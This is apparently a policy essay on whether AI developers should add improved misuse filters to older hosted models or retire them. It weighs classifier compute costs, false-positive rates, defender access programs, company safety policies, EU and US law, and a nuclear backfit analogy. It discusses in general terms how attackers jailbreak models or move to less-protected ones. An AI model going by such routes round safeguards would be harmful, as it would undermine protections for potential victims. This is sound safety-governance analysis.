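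Developers therefore have some control over the share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere. In the invented example, that share might be 80% when the other companies have no filters and fall to 20% if they all add them. The first company's unchanged filter would then prevent 720 attempts instead of 180.

A rating based on capability gain can hide this. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic. It says this gives an attacker little because black-market services and other language models with fewer safeguards can already do the same thing. The black-market services are a good reason for a low score, but the other language models are a weaker reason if their developers could protect them but haven't.

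The problem can arise within one company. Five of the models that could write the exploit demonstration from Amazon's report on Fable 5 were Anthropic's own. Anthropic does not control GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, but it could have put a stronger filter on Haiku 4.5 or Opus 4.6.

One fix would be to compare an older model only with ordinary hacking tools and open-weight models, leaving out any model that its developer could still protect. An older hosted model that is better than all of these would then count as a real risk, even if many similar hosted models were on sale. The Forum would be a natural place to agree on such a rule, although an agreement among its members wouldn't bind a company like Moonshot.

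Even if every developer of hosted models took part, their filters would only keep a dangerous ability from attackers until an open-weight model acquired it. Open-weight models took about four months to match Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. Kimi K3's results suggest that, by the summer of 2026, they still couldn't write the hardest exploits that the best US models can.

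## What does it cost to protect an older model, and when is retiring it cheaper?

A filter on an older model may be of much use for only a few months before free alternatives catch up with the model, so its cost matters. The developer has to pay for computing and staff time, and customers have some requests blocked and need to retest their products. Retiring the model removes these burdens but creates others.

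### Compute

Developers have published very different figures for the computing that safeguards add, partly because the figures measure different things:

| Safeguard | Extra compute | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's text classifiers (2025) | 23.7% | The model they guarded |
| Anthropic's two-stage system with an activation probe (2026) | About 1% | Claude Opus 4, on its own traffic |
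| OpenAI's monitoring (2026) | About 20% | The research runs being monitored |

The first figure comes from Sharma and colleagues and the second from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Both are for filters that check conversations for help with weapons. OpenAI's 20% figure is for monitoring its own research, and OpenAI warns that the cost varies a lot between workloads. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the cost of adding a cyber filter to an older model. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the monitoring cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

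The drop from 23.7% to about 1% came largely from checking fewer conversations closely. Cunningham and colleagues give enough detail to reconstruct the last part of it. Say that running the accurate second classifier on one conversation costs 1 unit. In the text-only version, a smaller classifier costing about a third as much read everything and passed on about 10% of traffic. In the final version, a nearly free probe read everything and passed on about 5.5%:

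- Text only: 0.33 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.43 units per conversation
- With a probe: 0 + (0.055 × 1) = 0.055 units per conversation

The first is about eight times the second, which matches the reported difference. Most of the text-only version's cost comes from the first reading of conversations that turn out to be harmless.

A developer that skipped the probe on Opus 4 would therefore pay for about 8% extra compute instead of 1%, for as long as the model stays in use.

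The percentage overhead would be higher on a small, cheap model. A classifier that costs $1 to run on a batch of conversations adds 1% if the model costs $100 to run on them, and 10% if the model costs $10. But the total bill falls as customers leave, because the developer pays only for the conversations it checks.

### Staff time

The cost of testing a model doesn't fall as customers leave. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final 2026 system, roughly a working year for one person. Testing six older models as thoroughly would take over 10,000 hours. A developer could probably need far fewer hours if it reused the text classifier, but it would still have to test each model separately.

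The people who can do this work probably also prepare safeguards for new models, and they are already a bottleneck. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT and Codex users got GPT-5.5 as soon as it was released in April 2026, but business customers had to wait for the API version until OpenAI finished adding cybersecurity guardrails. If safeguards can delay the newest model, which has the most revenue riding on it, older models are likely to wait longer for theirs.

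The same thing happened on a larger scale in August, when OpenAI expanded its testing of safeguards for the unreleased Astra model while its engineers reviewed research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely restart. OpenAI described the result as "great cost and delays to frontier research". Most of this was internal security work, so it doesn't show what a customer-facing filter would cost, but it does show that scarce staff go first to unreleased models and internal research.

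Protecting the most capable model first also makes sense in terms of risk. But the argument is weaker for safeguards that take little work to extend, such as account bans or a text classifier already used on several models.

### Ten million requests

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate filter blocks mostly honest people. Suppose an older model receives 10 million requests in a month, 100 of them are misuse, and a new filter catches 95% of the misuse. These numbers are invented. The number of harmless requests blocked is:

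harmless requests × false-positive rate = 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

| False-positive rate | Misuse blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocks for each misuse blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95 | About 50,000 | About 526 |
| 0.05% | 95 | About 5,000 | About 53 |

Catching 99% of misuse instead of 95% would stop four more attempts, while cutting the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would keep about 45,000 legitimate requests from being wrongly flagged. A developer with time for only one of these improvements should usually reduce false positives.

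The tradeoff looks worse if attackers can switch to another model. If 80% of the blocked attempts succeed there, the filter prevents only 19 attempts and, even at the lower rate, blocks about 263 harmless requests for each one it prevents.

The filter can also look more worthwhile as a model ages and matters less commercially. Suppose honest customers move to newer models and traffic falls to 1 million requests, but the 100 attempts at misuse continue because the older model is easier to abuse. At the lower false-positive rate, the filter would now block about 500 harmless requests, or roughly five for each attempt at misuse. Whether this happens depends on how much misuse each model attracts, which developers rarely publish.

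To judge whether the two rates are realistic, we can compare them with Anthropic's 2026 system, which refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That system screens for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few customers discuss. A cyber filter has to deal with everyday programming, so its rate is probably higher.

### Products built on a fixed snapshot

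Someone chatting with a model can rephrase a blocked question in a minute. An automated product may simply stop.

Consider a coding agent that makes 200 requests to finish one job, and suppose that any block ruins the job. If each request has an independent 0.05% chance of a wrongful block, the chance of losing the job is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^200 ≈ 9.5%

At a rate of 0.5%, it is about 63%. Real blocks are less evenly spread. A company that summarizes recipes might never see one, while a company that scans software for flaws might see them all day, so a low average can hide a serious problem for a few customers.

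After a developer adds a filter, customers who chose a fixed model snapshot have to retest their products and decide how to handle blocked requests. They get no obvious benefit, since the filter mainly protects other people.

Resellers add to the work. Even Anthropic's program for loosening cyber safeguards needs a different setup on each cloud. On one Google service, according to Anthropic, a customer has to turn on data sharing separately for each model and location it uses. Each older model added to such a scheme means more settings for customers to change and another thing that can go wrong.

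### Verified access for defenders

Security professionals bear more of the cost than most customers, because their ordinary work resembles an attack. Verified access is the main remedy. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now has three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorized attack testing and exploit development | Authorized attack testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
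| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Besides identity checks, Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and access keys that the customer replaces at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it also requires phishing-resistant logins and bans long-lived keys. These rules make sense given how many attackers have used stolen keys, but a volunteer who maintains an open-source project may find them a lot of work to set up.

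Members must also let Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse. Organizations that already have an exemption for Claude Fable or Mythos models can avoid this for internal use. Approval covers work on the member's own systems. A firm that tests clients' systems needs separate approval for each service it sells. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police.

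Anthropic warns approved members that their permitted work may still be blocked. In Anthropic's hacking test of Opus 5.5, the defensive tier's settings still blocked most attempts, although the test's challenges were closer to attack testing than to defense.

The new tiers for verified users start with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so they leave out the models that the old program covered. In October 2026, Anthropic told existing members that they would keep their access to those older models on the old terms, and that it would move them to a suitable tier for the new ones without their having to reapply.

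By early December, Anthropic had removed that promise from its help page. This may have been routine cleanup after the transition, and Anthropic has not announced an end to the old access. But it hasn't offered new applicants looser safeguards on the earlier models. A penetration tester who joins today can get looser safeguards on Opus 5.5 but apparently not on Opus 4.8.

If Anthropic put a stricter cyber filter on Opus 4.6 now, a defender who kept getting blocked would have no obvious way to get an exemption and would have to move to a newer model. To avoid that, Anthropic would need to extend the tiers to Opus 4.6 too, which would mean more work for its staff.

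OpenAI, by contrast, was at first only preparing a program to give defenders enhanced capabilities, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans to Offer AI Models’ Enhanced Capabilities to Cyberdefense Workers* reports. Codersera's blog post *OpenAI May 2026* links the name Trusted Access for Cyber to a limited preview of a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on 7 May 2026. In August, OpenAI introduced its two Daybreak tiers, the general-purpose Blue and Red, and recommended Blue for most defensive work.

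Defenders who use OpenAI's cyber models also have to keep changing models. OpenAI will shut down the GPT-5.5 cyber preview on 1 February 2027, with just under three months' notice, and tells users to switch to "the most capable cyber model available to you".

### Retiring the model

Retiring a model works like a filter that blocks every request to it, harmful or not. Honest users then move to another model, and so do some attackers, as the bird flu researcher did when Anthropic deprecated Claude Sonnet 4.

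Developers retire models mostly to save on the cost of running them. In November 2026, OpenAI said it will generally retire models two generations back because "that frees up compute so more people can use our more capable models", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

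In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, two commenters questioned whether keeping an older model running is expensive. One asked how OpenAI could afford to have around a hundred models in its API if it were. The other expected most of the cost to come from answering millions of users, so a rarely used model should be cheap. Neither had inside figures. But if keeping an older model running is expensive and filtering it adds around 1%, the filter's cost will seldom determine whether the model is kept.

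"Retired" can also mean less than it seems to. OpenAI often removes a model from ChatGPT long before it removes it from the API:

| Model | Date set for leaving ChatGPT | API shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| o3 | 26 August 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 October 2026 | No date announced by 18 November 2026 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and by 17 September had announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex on every plan, as Дорошенко reported in *OpenAI відправляє GPT-5.5 «на пенсію» через пів року після релізу*. Developers could still use it through the API. An attacker who builds automated tools would want the API anyway, so removing GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT gave little of the protection that a filter would.

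Notice periods delay retirement further. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available API models, at least three months for specialized versions, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster shutdown. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for public models. In ChatGPT, OpenAI gave 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade*.

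OpenAI gave exactly three months' notice of GPT-4o's API shutdown on 14 October 2026. That is half the minimum it promises for generally available models, and its deprecation list doesn't explain the difference.

For customers, the work of switching models depends on how deeply they have built the old one into their products. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation service that any workflow calling Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 would fail after that date. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex for users signed in with ChatGPT, it told them to update default settings, saved preferences, custom agents and scheduled tasks. Customers who paid to tune a model on their own examples lose more, because the tuned version disappears with the original. On 6 January 2027, eight days before it shuts down GPT-4o, OpenAI will also stop letting existing customers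 create new tuned versions through its self-service system.

Moving to a newer model can also raise the customer's bill. 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026) argues that newer models use more tokens on reasoning before they answer, so customers forced off an economical older model pay more. This is plausible for some tasks, but OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% that July, so customers who could use a smaller model might have paid less.

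A developer can't assume that retiring a model from its own platforms removes it everywhere, because resellers may set their own dates. Anthropic's retirement dates, for example, apply only to the platforms it operates. When GitHub (2026) announced the removal of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Copilot, its coding assistant, it made an exception for individual subscribers who had paid for a year.

### Finding the break-even month

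Suppose a developer has to choose between protecting an older model and retiring it early. Protection has a fixed cost for testing and a monthly cost for compute, reviewing flagged conversations and handling complaints. Early retirement has a one-off cost for moving customers ahead of schedule, which includes technical help, discounts and the profit from those who leave for a competitor. The break-even month is:

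(cost of moving customers − testing cost) ÷ monthly running cost

With invented figures of $900,000 for moving customers, $300,000 for testing and $50,000 a month for running the safeguard, the answer is 12 months:

| Months the model stays on sale | Cost of protecting it | Cost of retiring it early |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $450,000 | $900,000 |
| 6 | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| 12 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
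| 18 | $1,200,000 | $900,000 |

Protecting the model would be cheaper than retiring it early if the developer planned to keep it for less than a year, but more expensive if it planned to keep the model for longer.

A required notice period makes early retirement more expensive. Suppose the developer must give six months' notice and wants the model protected in the meantime. It then has to pay for testing and six months of running costs even if it retires the model early, which brings the total cost of early retirement to $1.5 million. The break-even point moves from 12 months to 24. The developer could save money by leaving the model unprotected during the notice period, but attackers would then have six more months to exploit it.

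The calculation leaves out what the model costs to run and what customers pay for it. If the developer needs the computers for a newer model, retiring the older one can be worthwhile much sooner. A model may be worth protecting for longer if it has a few large customers who have built complicated products around it.

It also omits the third option, which is to leave the model as it is. This requires no testing or migration, so it is the cheapest choice for the developer in the short run. But the harm from misuse falls mainly on other people, so a developer that looks only at its own budget will protect too few older models.

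### People who depend on a model

Retiring a model can distress its users, which doesn't appear in a developer's accounts. The 2025 protests that brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT spread around the world under the hashtag #keep4o. In November 2026, the news that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December drew a similar but apparently smaller reaction. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発 「GPT-4o」に続き、旧モデルの存続求める声* describes users who called the model a creative partner or compared its retirement to losing a friend. Some said they couldn't recreate the rhythm of their conversations by copying their documents and settings to a new model.

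These posts come from people upset enough to write them, so they don't show how many users feel this way. But the loss is real for those who do, and a more capable replacement doesn't necessarily make up for it. One user told OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model usable for cybersecurity research. TechRadar, which quotes the comment, doesn't say whether the newer models were worse at the work or blocked more of it. If they blocked more, retiring the older model affected this user the same way a stricter filter on it would have.

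Attachment can also be a reason for concern. GPT-4o, for example, was the model in the lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. A developer that keeps such a model for the people who love it also keeps it available to people it might harm. For most users who are attached to the model, rerouting a few sensitive messages is probably a smaller loss than retirement, although many objected to rerouting too.

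A company can limit access to an older model instead of removing it entirely. OpenAI lets administrators of business and university accounts turn on some older models for a transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. It may also sell dedicated capacity to developers who need a model after its API shutdown. Reddit users suggested keeping older models in ChatGPT for an extra charge or with a usage limit. Anthropic has done something like this with Claude Opus 3, which it kept available to paying users of its app and to developers who ask for access.

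When a model has fewer users, its developer can rely more on knowing who they are. Anthropic could check each applicant for access to Opus 3, which might take less work than building a new probe for a model from 2024. It hasn't said whether it checks applicants for misuse. Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so it could bring back a retired model behind a newer filter.

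## Do company policies or laws require safeguards to be extended?

Company policies and laws mostly don't require this. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to add each improved safeguard to the models it has already released, and neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on frontier models requires it. Some of these policies and laws require a developer to keep the risk from its models below a certain level, which can occasionally force it to add a safeguard to an older model.

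Nearly all policies and laws on AI resemble a rule that every car on the road must have working brakes, rather than a rule that a manufacturer must fit any better brakes it designs to every car it has ever sold.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds:

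- AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- AI that can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones.
- AI that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that it could plausibly carry out disastrous sabotage.
- AI that can automate research, or dramatically speed it up, in fields such as AI itself.

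None of the four is about customers using Claude to hack, so the policy doesn't require a cyber filter on any model, new or old. Anthropic says it addresses other kinds of harm elsewhere, such as in its usage policy.

For models past the first threshold, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. The promise covers any model with the dangerous ability, whatever its age, so Claude Opus 4.6 should keep its biology classifiers for as long as it is on sale. But this is only a minimum, so Anthropic could build a far better classifier for its newest model and leave the old one on Opus 4.6 without breaking the promise. A model below the threshold, such as Haiku 4.5, needs no classifier unless new evidence shows that it has crossed it.

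The policy gives Anthropic a regular occasion to look for such evidence. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models. The report must describe each model's capabilities, its safeguards and how well they work, although Anthropic can analyze similar models as a group. Anthropic therefore has to reconsider its older models each time, but it may conclude that they need no new safeguards.

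Anthropic can also remove safeguards, but once it has described one in a Risk Report, it must either keep the safeguard as described or report any noteworthy change. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

The policy comes closest to requiring upgrades in a clause called "general upleveling". If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection against one of the policy's main risks, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to match it. For example, if OpenAI put an excellent biology filter on all its older models, Anthropic might have to try to do the same. The clause doesn't apply to improvements Anthropic makes itself, which is strange, since it knows more about those than about a competitor's.

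Another clause affects the argument that attackers could use someone else's model. Anthropic may find that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but want to justify continuing partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. It must then compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and discuss the benefits of "continuing to maintain our existing models". If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. These requirements make the argument harder to use casually, but they apply only to catastrophic risks.

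In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic promised that if it decided a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and couldn't provide them immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. This would have covered a model found to be dangerous after release. Version 3.4 has no equivalent promise. Anthropic explains the broader change by arguing that if careful developers stop and their competitors don't, the least careful ones will determine the pace of development.

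In October 2024, Anthropic also described plans to update its classifiers regularly with data from monitoring, bug bounties and red-teaming. If several models share a text classifier, one update could improve protection for all of them. But Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding.

Anthropic's newer plans are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company doesn't treat these as hard commitments. One goal could help older models. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set out to build an internal method for breaking its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. It built an automated system and marked the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. If the system works as well on older models, Anthropic could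 test a classifier on each of them without paying for thousands of hours of human attacks, though the goal doesn't commit it to doing so.

The policy's most demanding promises apply to "highly capable" models, those past the threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met on 10 November 2026, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. So for now, these promises add no protection to customers' older models.

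### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level in a dangerous ability can't go on sale until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards are good enough, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

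Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's covers hacking. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and, in *Path to Astra*, designated Astra as the first Critical model.

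Astra's rating apparently doesn't change what the framework requires for Sol. Sol's own rating hasn't changed, so OpenAI doesn't have to give it the stronger protections it developed for Astra. OpenAI does have to keep Sol's risks sufficiently minimized if "deploy" includes continuing to serve a model as well as launching it, which is the more sensible reading. But the rule is easiest to apply at launch. OpenAI publishes its findings under the framework when it releases a frontier model, which happens only once per model.

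OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a new review of an existing model if the company changes how it offers the model so much that the earlier reports no longer fit, for example by letting customers fine-tune it. Adding a better filter to another model doesn't count as such a change.

OpenAI can also loosen its framework in response to competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Under Anthropic's upleveling clause, a competitor's better safeguard can instead raise the standard. Neither clause mentions older models, but OpenAI's reasoning could easily extend to them, because competitors are more likely to have comparable models by the time a model is a year old.

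On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it would change the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, but gave no date. The change would be a good opportunity for OpenAI to say what happens to a released model when a better safeguard exists. OpenAI could copy its August monitoring rule, which applies to its own training and testing of any model at least as capable as Sol. A similar rule for customers' use would cover older models without anyone having to list them.

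Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also bases its requirements on capability. It sets "critical capability levels" for dangers that include cyberattacks. Before general release, a model that reaches one needs a safety case, a written argument that its safeguards are good enough. The February 2025 version said Google would update the safety case after release as red-teaming and its understanding of threats progressed, and might also update the model's safeguards. It therefore recognized that safeguards can become inadequate, but did not commit Google to updating them.

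### European law

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer has to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties continue after release, because the Act covers risks from a model's use as well as its launch. An older model that still poses a systemic risk therefore needs mitigation, but the Act doesn't explicitly require the best available.

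The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. The Code calls for safety measures that are appropriate, and robust against attackers, throughout a model's life. It also lists cyber offense among the risks every signatory must consider. The Code is therefore a stronger basis than Anthropic's own policy for a cyber filter on a model like Opus 4.6.

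Under the Code, a developer has to revisit its written risk assessment if it has good reason to think that its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. Several things could give it such a reason:

- **A change to the model or its tools.** New attack software that people connect to an older model would be an example.
- **An incident.** A serious attack carried out with the model would suggest that the safeguards are too weak.
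- **New evidence about testing.** A better evaluation may reveal an ability that earlier ones missed.

Building a better filter for a newer model may weaken the case for the older model, but doesn't by itself undermine it. If a developer accepted a risk because no practical filter existed, it can't honestly give that reason once it is running one on another model.

The Code also calls for an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, but only for a developer's most capable models. Once a newer generation surpasses a model, the developer may no longer have to update its report on this schedule. Anthropic's Risk Reports are broader because they cover all of its public models.

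If an official evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Act also lets the Commission request that the developer mitigate the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This power comes closest to a government order to retrofit an older model. Using it requires a finding about that particular model, so it suits a clear danger better than a routine improvement.

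For models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, the Act as adopted gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply. This looks like a large exemption for older models, but few of the models in question will last that long:

| Model | First released | API shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 14 January 2027 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 |

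The later deadline makes no difference for most of the models that attackers might now choose over a newer one. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out after the cut-off date, so they get no extra time. Claude Opus 3 could be an exception, because Anthropic still offers it to some users.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which deals with compensation, treats software as a product, even when it runs on the supplier's computers. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability for a defect that probably didn't exist when it released the product. It can't use this defense if the defect comes from the lack of a software update that was needed to keep the product safe and was within the manufacturer's control. This exception could matter a great deal for hosted models, because their developers control nearly everything about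 them.

Under the Directive, however, a product isn't defective merely because a better product or update exists. The Directive doesn't itself require companies to supply updates. A claimant would have to show that the older model had become less safe than people were entitled to expect, and pointing to the newest model's filter wouldn't be enough.

The types of damage the Directive covers also limit its effect on cyber misuse. Only individuals can claim, for harms such as injury, medically recognized psychological damage, and the loss of personal property or data. A company that loses money in a cyberattack cannot claim. A person harmed by conversations with a chatbot is much more likely to be covered, so the Directive probably gives developers more reason to extend protections like OpenAI's rerouting of distressed users than to extend cyber filters.

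None of this applies to models that were on the market by 9 December 2026, unless the developer later modifies them substantially. Adding a filter probably doesn't count, since it doesn't give the model new abilities or create new dangers. Courts may also have to decide when a hosted model is "put on the market", because a customer who signs up in 2027 doesn't receive a dated copy.

### State laws in the United States

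California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It mostly requires developers to publish information. Before releasing a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, a developer must publish a report on it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law doesn't require them to add a safeguard after an incident.

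California's law could affect older models because it requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If a company's framework promised to extend better safeguards to every model still on sale, and the company didn't do so, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This gives a cautious company a reason not to make the promise. A developer can change its framework, but it has to publish the new version with an explanation.

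It therefore matters which document counts as the framework. Anthropic says in its scaling policy that it addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so California may not be able to enforce the policy's promise to maintain or improve protections. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the separate framework weaker and says it has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. OpenAI also has two documents. OpenAI (2026) presents its Frontier Governance Framework as describing how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code, while the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law.

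SB 53 also covers only some cybercrime. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An extortion gang that uses an older model to write its tools and then runs the attack itself would usually fall outside this definition.

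New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports rather than a list of safeguards that every model must have.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes principles for federal AI legislation that would go further (Amodei, 2026). According to Mathur's summary in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would also examine models, and regulators could block a commercial release. These checks come early in a model's life, when a regulator can prevent the most harm. They would do little about a model that passed a year ago and now has weaker protection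 than its successor.

### The backfit rule for nuclear plants

US nuclear regulators have faced a version of this problem since at least 1970. They have had to decide which new safety features to require at plants that already have licenses. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1987), the government explained in 1970 that rapid changes in technology kept producing new safety features, so a licensed plant would always lack some of them.

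The regulators said they could require a change, or "backfit", if it gave substantial additional protection that the public needed. In 1985, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added that the benefits must justify the costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged this in court. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, the court ruled that the NRC can't consider cost when it decides what counts as "adequate protection", the minimum that the law demands. The NRC then adopted a revised rule in 1988, which was still substantially the same ten years later (NRC, 1998).

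The current text is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting*. Suppose the NRC wants an existing plant to install a better valve. It has to work through roughly these questions:

1. **Does the plant need the valve to comply with its license, the NRC's rules or its owner's written commitments?** If so, the NRC can require it without comparing costs and benefits.
2. **Does the plant need the valve for adequate protection?** If so, the NRC must require it, whatever it costs. The cost test also doesn't apply when the NRC is setting or changing the standard of adequate protection itself.
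3. **If neither is true, would the valve substantially increase the overall protection of the public or national security?** If it wouldn't, the NRC can't require it.
4. **Does that increase justify the direct and indirect costs for this plant?** The NRC can require the valve only if the answer is yes.

The exceptions in the first two steps still need a written justification. In an emergency, the NRC can order the change first and write the justification afterwards. If several changes would give adequate protection, the owner can ordinarily choose among them. Cost can be a factor in which change is made, but the plant must reach adequate protection regardless of cost.

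For the ordinary test, the rule lists factors the NRC should consider where relevant, including the change in risk to the public, installation and running costs, downtime, added complexity, the burden on NRC staff, the plant's age and design, and whether the change is temporary.

### Applying the test to a classifier

The rule doesn't apply to AI, but a developer could ask the same questions about an older model:

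| Case | Relevant part of the test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Biology filters found switched off on Anthropic's contractor platforms | Written commitments | Fix, without a cost test |
| New tools push an older model past a biology threshold | Adequate protection | Protect or withdraw, whatever the cost |
| Opus 4.7's cyber blocks added to Opus 4.6 in April 2026 | Substantial increase and cost | Probably add |
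| The same blocks added in December 2026 | Substantial increase and cost | Doubtful |
| Fable 5's stricter June classifier added to Haiku 4.5 | Substantial increase and cost | Don't add |

The first two cases are easy because the developer has already said what protection the model should have. In the contractor case, the filter was an existing protection that Anthropic had promised but failed to run. It would make no sense to ask whether keeping that promise was worth the money.

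The two Opus 4.6 cases differ only in their dates. Attackers couldn't yet download a model of similar skill in April, but they could by December, when Opus 4.6 might be only two months from retirement. A filter added then would still stop some careless or unskilled users, but it would be hard to call this a substantial increase in overall protection.

The rule doesn't define "substantial" with a number, so a developer would have to decide what it means for misuse. In the earlier invented example, the same filter prevented either 720 or 180 of 1,000 attempts, depending on how many attackers succeeded elsewhere. Most people would call 720 substantial, but whether 180 counts is arguable and should depend on how much harm each attempt could do.

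Several of the NRC's other factors also apply well to AI models. Downtime corresponds to customers' products stopping when the filter blocks a request. Complexity corresponds to software faults like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, and the burden on NRC staff corresponds to the time the developer's own testers spend. The model's age also matters, because a classifier may be less accurate on an older model.

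This approach has the advantage of making the developer write down its reasons. Even a one-page analysis would show whether Anthropic weighed the downsides before leaving Opus 4.6 without cyber blocks.

### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that the backfit rule restrains a regulator. It protects plant owners from having to rebuild whenever the government changes its requirements, and an owner who wants a better valve can still propose one without being ordered to. No US regulator licenses AI models in this way. A developer that applies the test to itself weighs its own costs against harm that falls mostly on others, and also judges whether the benefit is substantial. It could easily use the test to make a refusal look reasonable.

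"Adequate" also has a legal basis for reactors that it lacks for most AI misuse. A plant must meet a minimum standard before anyone compares costs. Anthropic's policy sets a similar minimum for biology but none for hacking, while OpenAI's sets one for hacking at the High level. Without a minimum, the cost test applies to every cyber safeguard, so a dangerous model could in principle remain unprotected because protecting it was expensive.

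Attackers also make the benefit harder to estimate, because people blocked on one model look for another. Installing a better valve in one reactor doesn't shift risk to other reactors in this way. A regulator that considered one developer at a time might never find a substantial benefit, so it would have to analyze all comparable hosted models together.

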